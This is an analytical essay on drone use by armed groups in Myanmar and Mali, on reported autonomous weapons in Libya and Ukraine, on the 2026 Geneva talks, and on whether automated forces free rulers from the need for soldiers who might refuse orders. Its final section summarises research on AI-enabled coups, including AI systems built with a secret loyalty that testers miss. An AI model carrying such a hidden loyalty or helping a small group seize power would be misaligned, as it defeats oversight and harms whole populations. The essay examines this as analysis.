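On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies, known together as the Three Brotherhood Alliance, began Operation 1027, an offensive named after its date. They were the Arakan Army, from Rakhine State on the west coast, and the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) and Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), both from northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. All three were much better armed than the PDFs, but ceasefires had kept them mostly out of the fighting since the coup. The alliance had spent months buying drones from Chinese sellers, and PDF members who joined the offensive already knew how to use them.

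The army held thousands of fortified positions in towns and on hilltops, many of which could support one another with artillery. The alliance had no jets and began with little artillery. Drones let it bomb many positions at once and wear down the defenders until infantry could isolate and overrun each base. Arnold estimates that the operation probably involved more than 20,000 bombs. A soldier who had retreated from one battle told ACLED that the bombs fell "one batch after another like rain". ACLED also reports that drones let resistance fighters take Shadaw, a town in Kayah State, without a firefight or a casualty.

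The alliance captured much of northern Shan State, including major crossings into China. In August 2024 it took Lashio, a garrison city with more than a dozen large military installations. Other groups attacked while the army was stretched, and the resistance as a whole seized nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of that year. According to a BBC study that Arnold cites, at the end of 2024 the army had stable control of 21 percent of the country's land, the resistance held over 40 percent, and the rest was contested. The army still held the largest cities.

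Several other things helped the alliance. Nearly three years of war had depleted the army, and the three groups planned and coordinated well. As they advanced, they captured artillery and used it against the next base. China was angry that the military had not closed the online-scam compounds along the Chinese border, and many analysts think China let the offensive go ahead. Some garrisons surrendered, with more than 2,000 soldiers giving up in the border town of Laukkai in January 2024.

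Ethnic armies had fought in these hills for decades without capturing fortified towns on anything like this scale, which is the best reason to think drones explain much of the success. But these groups had also never faced such a weakened army. Arnold calls drones essential to the operation while also listing most of these other causes, and no study has measured how much each contributed.

The resistance also attacked the air force on the ground. In April 2024 it sent drones against an air base and the military's headquarters in the capital. The attackers said they had killed two soldiers, and the army said it had shot down seven drones. In November, resistance groups attacked bases at Meiktila with 24 drones and damaged two transport aircraft and two weapons factories. The groups spent nearly a year planning that raid and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack.

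Arnold judges such raids too infrequent to stop the jets. The military's air strikes increased even as the resistance acquired a kind of bomber force. ACLED recorded 197 strikes in the first five months of 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in 2025, almost six times the 2023 figure.

### The army copies the method

Myanmar's army had used a small number of military drones for years, mainly for reconnaissance. In mid-2024 it bought a first batch of 2,000 to 3,000 Chinese farm drones, and that July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare with Chinese and Russian support. Its drones dropped bombs and found targets for jets and artillery. In Bhamo, a northern town that Kachin forces attacked in December 2024, army drones with thermal and night-vision cameras greatly slowed the attackers.

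By May 2025, ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strikes by the military. They killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. The true civilian share may be lower, because ACLED counts strikes during fighting as battles, so these figures leave out many of the strikes most likely to have killed fighters.

Jammers did much to weaken the resistance's drones. A jammed drone may crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. The army had owned a few jammers since early in the war, and it now put better Chinese and Russian models in almost all its major bases. One small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground, although richer groups such as the Kachin Independence Army sometimes coped. Jamming could also endanger bystanders. In November 2023 a resistance drone carrying a bomb lost its signal in the town of Muse, crashed into a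 monastery and injured a novice monk.

Jammers could not stop determined infantry from taking a base. At Falam, in the western state of Chin, resistance fighters captured the army's last base in the town with small arms, even though the army kept its jammers on and bombed continuously from jets.

China made it harder for Myanmar's resistance to replace drones. In September 2024 a deputy minister from Myanmar asked China to block exports of drones and parts to the resistance, and in November China began to tighten its controls. The price of a farm drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250, although inflation and Myanmar's falling currency contributed. China also pressed ethnic armies along its border to stop supplying ammunition to other groups.

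Higher prices and jamming reinforce each other. Suppose a group had $300,000 to spend and lost each drone after 20 bombing flights. At the 2023 price, it could buy 100 drones and make 2,000 flights. At the later price, it could buy only 48 drones, and if jamming also cut each drone's life to 10 flights, the group could make only 480 flights, less than a quarter as many.

The army also needed soldiers. It began conscription in February 2024, and Arnold writes that more than 70,000 conscripts took part in its 2025 counteroffensives. ACLED, however, reported that summer that the army still could not replace its losses and was forcing men who had returned from abroad to enlist. By August 2025 the army had retaken several important towns in Shan and Kayah and reopened several highways, but it had not recovered most of the towns it had lost or the large rural areas around them.

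The army regained some territory through diplomacy. Under Chinese pressure the MNDAA signed a ceasefire in January 2025, and in April it handed Lashio back to the army. The TNLA agreed to a truce that October and promised to withdraw from two towns.

The resistance had also become easier to hit. In 2021 its fighters could disappear into villages, but by 2024 many were defending towns. This cost them much of their advantage, as Deitchman's model would predict, and Arnold argues that fixed battles let the army concentrate its firepower. But a group that never holds ground may have even less chance of winning, since rebels in Balcells and Kalyvas's data did far better in conventional civil wars than in irregular ones.

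### Myanmar in late 2026

Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, became president in April 2026 after an election that military-backed parties dominated. The military has since been on the offensive in much of the country. In AsiaOne's *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance* (2026), Morgan Michaels, a researcher at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, identifies three main campaigns, against the Arakan Army in Rakhine, the Kachin Independence Army in the north and the Karen National Union along the Thai border. He says the military is trying to cut the routes and sources of income that armed groups depend on.

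Myanmar's army has gained ground in the south-east. On 10 November state media announced that it had captured a regional resistance headquarters and ten other bases. ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) noted that outsiders could not confirm the claim but nobody had challenged it. Around the same time the army began using FPV drones near the border town of Myawaddy. It did so after heavy infantry losses and Thai complaints about stray artillery shells, according to resistance officials cited in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026).

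The army has done worse in Rakhine. By early 2025 the Arakan Army held 14 of the state's 17 townships. Burma News International's *AA Offensive Reaches Outskirts of Rakhine Capital Sittwe* put the group's fighting about nine miles from Sittwe, the state capital, in July 2026. Burma News International's *Junta’s ‘Operation 4926’ Offensive Stalls in Myanmar’s Rakhine State* reported that the military launched a counteroffensive by land, sea and air on 4 September, and that it stalled within a week. Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) suggests that little had changed by early December.

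The Arakan Army's two northern allies made peace while it fought on, perhaps partly because of geography. The allies are based along the Chinese border, which China can close to restrict their trade, while Rakhine is on the opposite side of the country. Geography cannot explain everything, because the Arakan Army is also one of the strongest armed groups in Myanmar, and China still has some influence in Rakhine, where its oil and gas pipelines begin.

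In *Misreading Myanmar's War*, Myers (2026) argues that the military's recent gains do not mean it will soon win, although he thinks the resistance has weakened considerably since 2025. The stalemate continues to harm the population. The United Nations estimates that at least 100,000 people have died since the coup. In the last days of November 2026, the military killed nearly 80 people in attacks that hit a wedding venue, a neighbourhood and a school.

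Opposition groups said the air strike on the school, in the central region of Magway, killed at least 20 civilians. The military said it had hit a gathering of PDF fighters, harmed no civilians and acted on a tip from a civilian informer. If it did act on such a tip, the military still relied on one person to tell it who was in a building, despite having jets, thermal cameras and thousands of drones.

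### Mali, from a failed bomb to Kidal

Mali's army has been fighting both JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, and separatists led by Tuaregs, a people of the Sahara. The separatists want an independent state in the north, and most now belong to the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA). In November 2023 the army and Russian mercenaries drove the separatists out of Kidal, their main stronghold.

By then JNIM had already carried out the region's first recorded drone attack by an armed group. That September one of its drones dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) traces how the attacks developed from there.

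An FLA spokesman told reporters that Ukrainians had trained the separatists in 2023, in a 30-day course outside Mali. Ukraine had an obvious motive, since Russian forces were fighting for Mali's government. The spokesman denied that Ukrainians had taken part in operations, and the reporters could not establish who in Ukraine had helped. Ukraine's foreign ministry has firmly rejected accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the Sahel. Goxho (2026) also writes that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters. The spokesman's claim is somewhat easier to believe because it helps Mali's government portray the FLA as a foreign tool, though the FLA may like having a powerful ally.

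Separatists in Mali first used attack drones in July 2024, during a battle at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. By September 2025 they were striking the ground stations that the army used to control its Turkish drones. In March 2026 they sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of them, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

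In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) use Ukrainian training data to estimate that the 18 pilots in the Gao attack needed roughly 8,600 hours of training and about 180 practice drones. They adjusted the Ukrainian figures, which may still not transfer well to the Sahara. Even so, the price of a drone is clearly a poor guide to the cost of an attack like this one.

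On 25 and 26 April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked together in several parts of Mali. The FLA announced that it had retaken Kidal, but Lyammouri and Milnes write only that the two groups seized parts of the city. FPV drones struck the control station for the army's Turkish drones and nearby Malian and Russian positions. Fighters also captured a control station intact and held it briefly.

Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe drone skills learned in Ukraine as a major factor in the rebels' resurgence across the Sahel. The evidence is thinner at Kidal, where the FLA's published footage shows only four drone strikes in the whole operation. The group may have carried out others that it did not publish, and a few strikes can matter a great deal if they ground the other side's drones. But fighters on the ground had to take the city. JNIM's fuel blockade of the capital the year before had also relied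 mainly on ambushes.

Mali's Russian allies have responded much as Myanmar's army did. The Straits Times' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026) reported that the corps, which replaced the Wagner mercenaries, had introduced a new one-way attack drone and stepped up air strikes to regain the momentum it lost in April.

### Counting drone attacks

Two counts of armed groups' drone attacks in West Africa give similar totals for different things.

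| Source | Period | Groups | Area | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED data in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | JNIM, FLA and the FLA's predecessors | Four countries | 235, including 187 by JNIM |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | 1 September 2023 to 3 July 2026 | JNIM, the separatists and two Islamic State branches | Seven countries | 245 |

ACLED also attributes 15 attacks since 2024 to Islamic State West Africa Province, which fights mainly in Nigeria. Adding these brings its total to 250, close to the 245 counted by Lyammouri and Milnes. But their count ended more than four months earlier, so they recorded attacks at a faster rate, perhaps partly because they also covered Islamic State's Sahel branch and looked at more countries. ACLED's counting rules may also lower its total. In its Myanmar data, it treats several strikes on the same place on the same day as one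 event, and it does not list strikes during a battle separately.

Both totals count attacks rather than individual drones. Lyammouri and Milnes appear to count the 25 drones at Gao as a single attack. In Myanmar, ACLED recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by the resistance at over 600 places up to mid-2025. That figure is compatible with Arnold's estimate of 20,000 bombs in one offensive, because a single recorded strike can include many bombs. By ACLED's figures, the two main armed movements in Mali and its neighbours carried out about a ninth as many drone attacks as the resistance in Myanmar, over a similar number of years.

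Armed groups elsewhere have also taken up drones, and ACLED has counted 469 that have used them. Many of these are probably small units in Myanmar, where the resistance consists of hundreds of organisations. In Colombia, drone attacks rose from almost none in 2023 to dozens in 2024 and hundreds in 2025. M23, a Congolese group backed by Rwanda, claimed a drone attack in early 2026 on Kisangani airport, far from its front line. Sudan's army blamed the Rapid Support Forces for several days of drone strikes in May 2025 on Port Sudan, where the government was then based. *Drohnen in Afrikas Kriegen* (Schlindwein 2026) reports that combat drones have killed thousands of civilians in Sudan's war. In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had its own drone unit, which attacked army vehicles and commanders as the group took Aleppo in a few days and then Damascus in December 2024. The Washington Post reported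 that Ukraine had sent the Syrian rebels about 20 drone operators and 150 drones, though its sources thought this aid played only a modest role. Drones probably sped up the collapse of an army that already had little wish to fight.

### What drones replaced

Armed groups have ended what Niccola Milnes, speaking to Corey-Boulet and colleagues, called the state's "monopoly of the sky". Corey-Boulet and colleagues make the stronger claim that drones have deprived governments in the Sahel of air superiority. That would be wrong in Myanmar, at least, where the army's jets flew more often as the resistance's drones multiplied. An armed group with drones can make soldiers fear the sky, as guerrillas always have, without making its own side any safer.

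Drones served as the weapons and scouts that these groups lacked. In Operation 1027, the alliance used them in place of artillery and bombers until it had captured enough artillery. Drones let small groups watch and attack a base without losing fighters at its walls. They also made rear areas dangerous, so Mali's army had to worry about the stations behind its lines as well as the troops in front.

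Drones did not replace infantry. Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the main air base in Niger's capital in January 2026, but it is unclear whether its drones hit anything or only guided the assault. Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026) describes fighters who broke into the hangars on foot and damaged aircraft with mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Myanmar's army could clear towns and highways with the help of drones but lacked enough soldiers to occupy the countryside.

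Drones also could not make up for a shortage of rifle ammunition or get rival groups to cooperate. Once two members of the Three Brotherhood Alliance had most of what they wanted in their home areas, they had less reason to help the PDFs march on the cities. A population trying to remove its government needs forces that will keep fighting beyond their home areas, which the groups with the most drones did not do.

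Allen argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage, and that African governments will need several layers of defence to respond. Lyammouri and Milnes found attempts to stop drones with counter-drone systems in only ten of their 245 cases. Part of the groups' advantage in the Sahel therefore comes from governments' neglect, and it could shrink if those governments buy countermeasures and train soldiers to use them, as Myanmar's government did. But Myanmar's army still took more than two years to react, even though it had two rich suppliers and had air power long before its opponents did.

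### How much depended on foreign suppliers?

Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones has limited the damage armed groups do in the Sahel more than a lack of skill has. JNIM has mostly used drones that drop a bomb and return, which saves its stock. However, other analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that JNIM's one-way attacks increased in 2026. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, a number no armed group in the Sahel can approach without a factory or a state sponsor.

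Some armed groups are trying to build their own drones. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) reports on one that uses them against the military. Groups in Myanmar have assembled drones for years, but largely from commercial parts, so they too suffered when China tightened its border. Drone skills are easier to spread than parts, and United Nations experts reported that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach them to its West African branches. According to allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), both African armies and the groups they are fighting appear to be acquiring Ukrainian expertise.

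Commercial drones are harder to cut off than Stinger missiles. The supply of Stingers depended on one government, while armed groups can buy commercial drones unless someone stops them. China sold drones to both sides in Myanmar and did not seriously restrict the resistance's purchases until November 2024, about three years after the first recorded drone attack. By then, the resistance's victories had begun to threaten Chinese trade and investments. China's controls made drones scarcer and more expensive but did not end the trade.

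## How autonomous are today's weapons, and who can obtain them?

In late 2026, most of the drones that armies describe as using artificial intelligence still attack targets that a person has chosen, and the software takes over only for the final approach. Reports of weapons that selected their own targets in combat are rarer and harder to check. The best-known reports come from Libya in 2020, the front near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, and the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In each case the weapon belonged to a state or the forces of a recognised government.

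### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's recognised government went on the offensive, with Turkish help, against Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had been trying to take the capital for almost a year. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that larger armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that flies at its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

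The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or that any particular attack took place without a link to an operator, although newspapers announced the first killings by autonomous robots. The word "or" in the panel's account leaves open which weapon did what. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the website of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), collects experts' reactions. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said nobody knew whether it had, and he noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use, but added that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously would look exactly like one under manual control.

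Turkey denied the UN report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the official Ismail Demir as saying that Turkey could field an autonomous strike capability but that its forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet the company had advertised on-board learning software for use against targets that included people. Turkey and the company also had a reason to play down the report, since the panel listed the delivery of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation of the embargo.

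The Kargu-2, whatever it did, was a small part of what Turkey sent. Turkish frigates and air-defence guns kept Haftar's aircraft away, jammers neutralised his drones, and artillery shelled his old tanks. The panel also thought his units had neither the training nor the motivation to face such weapons.

### Guidance for the final approach

Ukraine and Russia have used automation on a far larger scale, mostly for the last part of a drone's flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that this was the only stage at which either army had widely used machine vision before summer 2026.

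The Ukrainian brigade Khartiia uses a drone called Bumblebee from a company of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In March, the brigade's soldiers said the drone's software helps to pick out a particular target at a base, lock on and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів*, 2026). A person may still choose the target when no pilot is flying the drone, so it is unclear whether the Bumblebee ever works as an autonomous weapon.

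Russia's long-range drones and missiles have similar abilities. Some can navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026). American cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. The newer software is cheap, needs little space or power, and can be transferred from one type of aircraft to another.

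People may still control a weapon that has no crew. In 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder reported that in a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test from two years earlier, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said ten drones cut their communications, searched an area near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and attacked what they found. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) quotes him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", and reports at least two deaths.

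Later articles repeat this account without adding a second witness. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but he also makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Drones that have cut their communications send back no video, so somebody must have watched from elsewhere or counted the dead afterwards, but no such evidence is public.

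Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, although officials have discussed loosening the ban with defence companies. One academic concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved works better. This is a reasonable guess, since an army short of soldiers would have had good reason to repeat a very successful test, but the ban could also explain why it was not repeated.

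If the account is true, people chose an area and assumed that everyone in it was an enemy, so the drones did not solve the identification problem. That assumption may hold on a front line that civilians have left, but it seldom holds in an insurgency.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators told the New York Times, in an investigation published on 24 August, that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six in the group had transmitted a signal. Each had an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain and, they said, code for the kinds of object the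 drone should attack.

The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drone, but a much simpler drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link. The claim that this one selected a target therefore depends on the experts' reading of the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Although the evidence comes from one side in the war, it is far better than the evidence from Libya or Bakhmut.

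On this account, a person sent the drone to the petrol station, and the software searched there for something it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. By the UN chair's reading, the weapon was autonomous because people specified only a category of target. It was not searching for people, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

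Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones around the city since May. In occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing software that selects its own targets. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August.

### What still limits autonomous weapons

Software can recognise a tank or a radar far more easily than a fighter in civilian clothes. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu suggests in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) that software could learn to recognise uniforms and weapons. But guerrillas often wear no uniform, and farmers may carry rifles to defend their land.

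Suppose 30 men in a valley carry rifles and 10 of them are insurgents. A drone that recognised rifles perfectly and attacked every man carrying one would attack 20 men who were not insurgents. A better camera would not help, because carrying a rifle does not show which side a man is on.

Wounded and surrendering fighters present a similar difficulty. A machine might detect that a man has thrown down his rifle, but it might not recognize that a man still holding one is unconscious. Nasu proposes using such weapons only where commanders expect no civilians and have taken precautions to make sure. A government fighting guerrillas in villages could follow that advice only by emptying the villages first, as Britain did in parts of Malaya.

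This difficulty mostly affects the state. Soldiers wear uniforms, drive military vehicles and live in bases, so software can recognise them much more easily than it can recognise members of an armed group.

Autonomy also changes which countermeasures work. Defenders cannot jam a link that the drone does not use, so they have to hide from its camera or mislead it, for example with dummy targets. In 2021, Kallenborn cited a study in which changing a single pixel made a vision system misread an image. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but it is still hard for outsiders to know how often it fails in combat. Even the army that launched the drones may not know. Small Wars Journal warns that there may be no video or operator's log to examine after an attack.

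Batteries limit how much ground a small drone can search, so someone still has to know roughly where the enemy is. The Harpy, which has an engine, can circle for up to nine hours, but a small quadcopter with a warhead can usually fly for about half an hour or less. Suppose it has ten minutes left when it arrives, flies at 15 metres a second and sees a strip 200 metres wide. It can then search 1.8 square kilometres. Searching a district of 1,000 square kilometres once would take about 560 such drones, and they would miss anyone indoors.

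Whether an on-board computer is worth buying in large numbers depends on how much jamming there is. For example, a $300 computer would raise the price of a $500 drone by 60%.

| Drones that hit, out of 100 | Cost per hit without the computer | Cost per hit with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| 32 | $1,563 | $2,500 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| 70 | $714 | $1,143 |
| 100 | $500 | $800 |

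*Illustrative prices, divided by the share of drones that hit.*

If jamming lets only 20 in 100 ordinary drones hit their targets, adding the computer lowers the cost per hit once more than 32 in 100 hit. If 70 in 100 would hit without the computer, even perfect guidance would raise the cost per hit.

### What a state has that an armed group lacks

States and armed groups can both buy commercial drones, cameras and small computers, and download general object-recognition software. Sanctions do little to limit this access. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia, but resellers offer it there. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) quotes a company statement that "students, developers and start-ups" use the product. A shop that sells to all these groups would struggle to identify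 a customer who is building a weapon.

| What it takes | A state | An armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Factories or large contracts | Small lots of commercial models, or gifts from a sponsor |
| Data | Footage from its own sensors and battles | Public images and its own drone videos |
| Computing | Data centres, its own or rented | Rented capacity, or software that others have trained |
| Testing | Ranges, engineers and drones to waste | Few drones to spare |
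| Supply | Guarded depots and several routes | Smuggling routes that a neighbour can close |

*A general comparison. Groups with a state sponsor may have much more.*

States can test drones more freely than armed groups can. Russia could send waves of drones at Zaporizhzhia for weeks and send more when some failed to explode. Groups like those that raided the Meiktila air base in Myanmar have fewer drones left for an attack each time they lose one in a trial.

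Software might spread faster than hardware. A working targeting program can be copied at almost no cost, and a sponsor could send it to an armed group without a physical shipment. The group would still need suitable drones and people who could tell when the program was making mistakes.

There appears to be no confirmed case of an armed group using an autonomous weapon that recognises its targets. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video from Mali in which a drone "locks on" to a Russian vehicle and dives, but the phrase is not evidence of machine guidance, because the drone is a first-person-view (FPV) model, which has a pilot.

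Cost may be part of the reason. Governments in the Sahel rarely use counter-drone systems, so groups there would gain little from paying for drones that resist jamming. Groups in Myanmar, where the army jams heavily, have much more reason to pay for them. A first use could also go unnoticed, since from a distance it would look like any other drone attack.

Some definitions of autonomous weapons are broad enough to include landmines, which attack without a human decision at that moment and which armed groups have laid for generations. These groups do not seem to have a weapon that searches for a particular kind of target.

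### What the Geneva conference decided

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members gave a group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

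Supporters of a treaty had wanted far more. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

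The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows how isolated the objectors were, although JURIST says the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block the experts' text, however many states support it.

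Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours announced that they were leaving the treaty because they feared an invasion.

### Would controls or a treaty reach armed groups?

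Export controls work best against someone who needs large quantities of something that few people sell. They therefore restrict an armed group's access to drones more than its access to computers or software. Chinese border controls made drones much more expensive for Myanmar's resistance. But customs officers can't stop a group from downloading software, and a group that wants 50 small computers needs only a few sympathetic buyers abroad. Russia obtained such computers for its drones despite heavy sanctions.

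An embargo is weaker still when the supplier is a government. The UN had banned arms transfers to Libya since 2011, but Turkish warships, howitzers and Kargu-2s still arrived, and the UN Panel of Experts on Libya could do little more than list them. The panel also listed a Harpy without naming who had sent it.

A treaty would probably restrain states that already worry about these weapons, and it might make their companies more careful about customers. Nasu doubts that it would do much else. He argues that states keep weapons treaties only when they share an interest in them and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefits. He also says existing law already forbids weapons that cannot tell fighters from civilians and holds the commander who launches one responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that a war-crimes conviction requires proof of intent, which is difficult when a commander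 chose only a type of target and nobody saw what the drone attacked. He adds that the experts' latest draft places no responsibility on manufacturers. The two views are compatible, because a commander can be legally responsible and still be unlikely to be convicted.

Rebels cannot join such a treaty, but it could still bind them. A 2001 amendment, which many members have accepted, applies the convention's rules to every party in a civil war, although states may exclude such wars from a new protocol. The rules may still be hard to enforce. Dozens of armed groups have signed pledges not to use anti-personnel mines, but usually because they wanted recognition or the support of local people, and a group that cares about neither would have no reason to sign.

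The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest mainly to military objects. If both sides obeyed, the rules would hurt a government more than the guerrillas, who could still send autonomous drones against its vehicles and aircraft but have few of their own. That may be another reason for governments facing rebellions to resist such rules.

The convention does not apply to riots or to isolated and sporadic violence. A protocol with the same scope would therefore not cover a government's use of autonomous weapons against protesters before any war had begun.

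## What changes when a ruler no longer needs soldiers to obey?

A population facing its own ruler rarely wins by fighting alone, but it may not have to if soldiers and police refuse to fight it. Automated weapons could remove that possibility because they have no relatives in the crowd and cannot desert. A ruler with enough of them might survive a revolt that would have brought down one who depended on soldiers.

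On a Sunday in March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, fired on crowds and killed dozens of people. Some of the same soldiers mutinied the next day, much of the garrison joined them, and the tsar abdicated that week. The crowds had few weapons and could not have beaten the garrison in a fight.

### From cheap rifles to obedient machines

The idea that some weapons favour rulers long predates autonomous weapons. George Orwell argued in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* that expensive, complicated weapons tend to produce despotism, while cheap, simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical, and rifles and hand grenades democratic. Almost any country could make muskets, which he thought had helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Because the atomic bomb required so much industry, he expected two or three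 great states to monopolise it and perhaps threaten only people who could not retaliate.

Orwell's forecast for "subject peoples" proved too gloomy. Most European colonies in Asia and Africa were independent within about twenty years, and in Lyall and Wilson's data states won only a third of their guerrilla wars after 1945. His rule also considers only who can obtain a weapon, not who has to operate it. A bomber was expensive, but it needed a crew and mechanics who might refuse to attack their own city. An autonomous drone could be cheap enough to count as democratic by Orwell's rule and still let a ruler do without a crew.

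In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, argued that autocrats would want such weapons for use at home, even if they had no foreign enemy to fight. She started from a theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that leaders survive by rewarding the people who keep them in power. An autocrat has to pay the police and militias who frighten everyone else, and has to worry that they will become dissatisfied. Autonomous weapons linked to surveillance would need no wages and would have no political views that could change.

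Roff considered two objections. The first is that rulers will always need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return. She agreed that this had been true of every regime so far, but pointed out that all of them had relied on people to carry out violence. The second is that people eventually rise up against terror. She replied that they might not, and that the result would depend on the regime's technology and on how much money it got from natural resources or foreign aid.

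*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that badly harms the population its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on workers. The closest existing examples are states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily than other states can.

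Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push governments towards automation. A democracy could therefore automate its army to deter a foreign enemy and find only years later that it had also removed a restraint on its own leaders, because it no longer relied on soldiers who could refuse orders.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many others, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials could end this need. Leaders might openly make such systems loyal to themselves, or someone might build in a secret loyalty that testers miss. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself. That group might be generals, company executives or an elected government that wants to stay in office.

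### What the chance of defection is worth

Suppose that people think a revolt is worth its risks only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of success. Soldiers defect with probability 0.4. If they do, the revolt succeeds 60 percent of the time, and if they stay loyal it succeeds 5 percent of the time. The overall chance of success is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27

or 27 percent, so the revolt is worth the risk. If the ruler has no soldiers who could defect, the chance is 5 percent and people stay at home.

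The ruler can make the same calculation. At 27 percent, the ruler may prefer making concessions to facing a revolt. At 5 percent, the ruler has little reason to make any, so the population would lose them even if the machines never fired.

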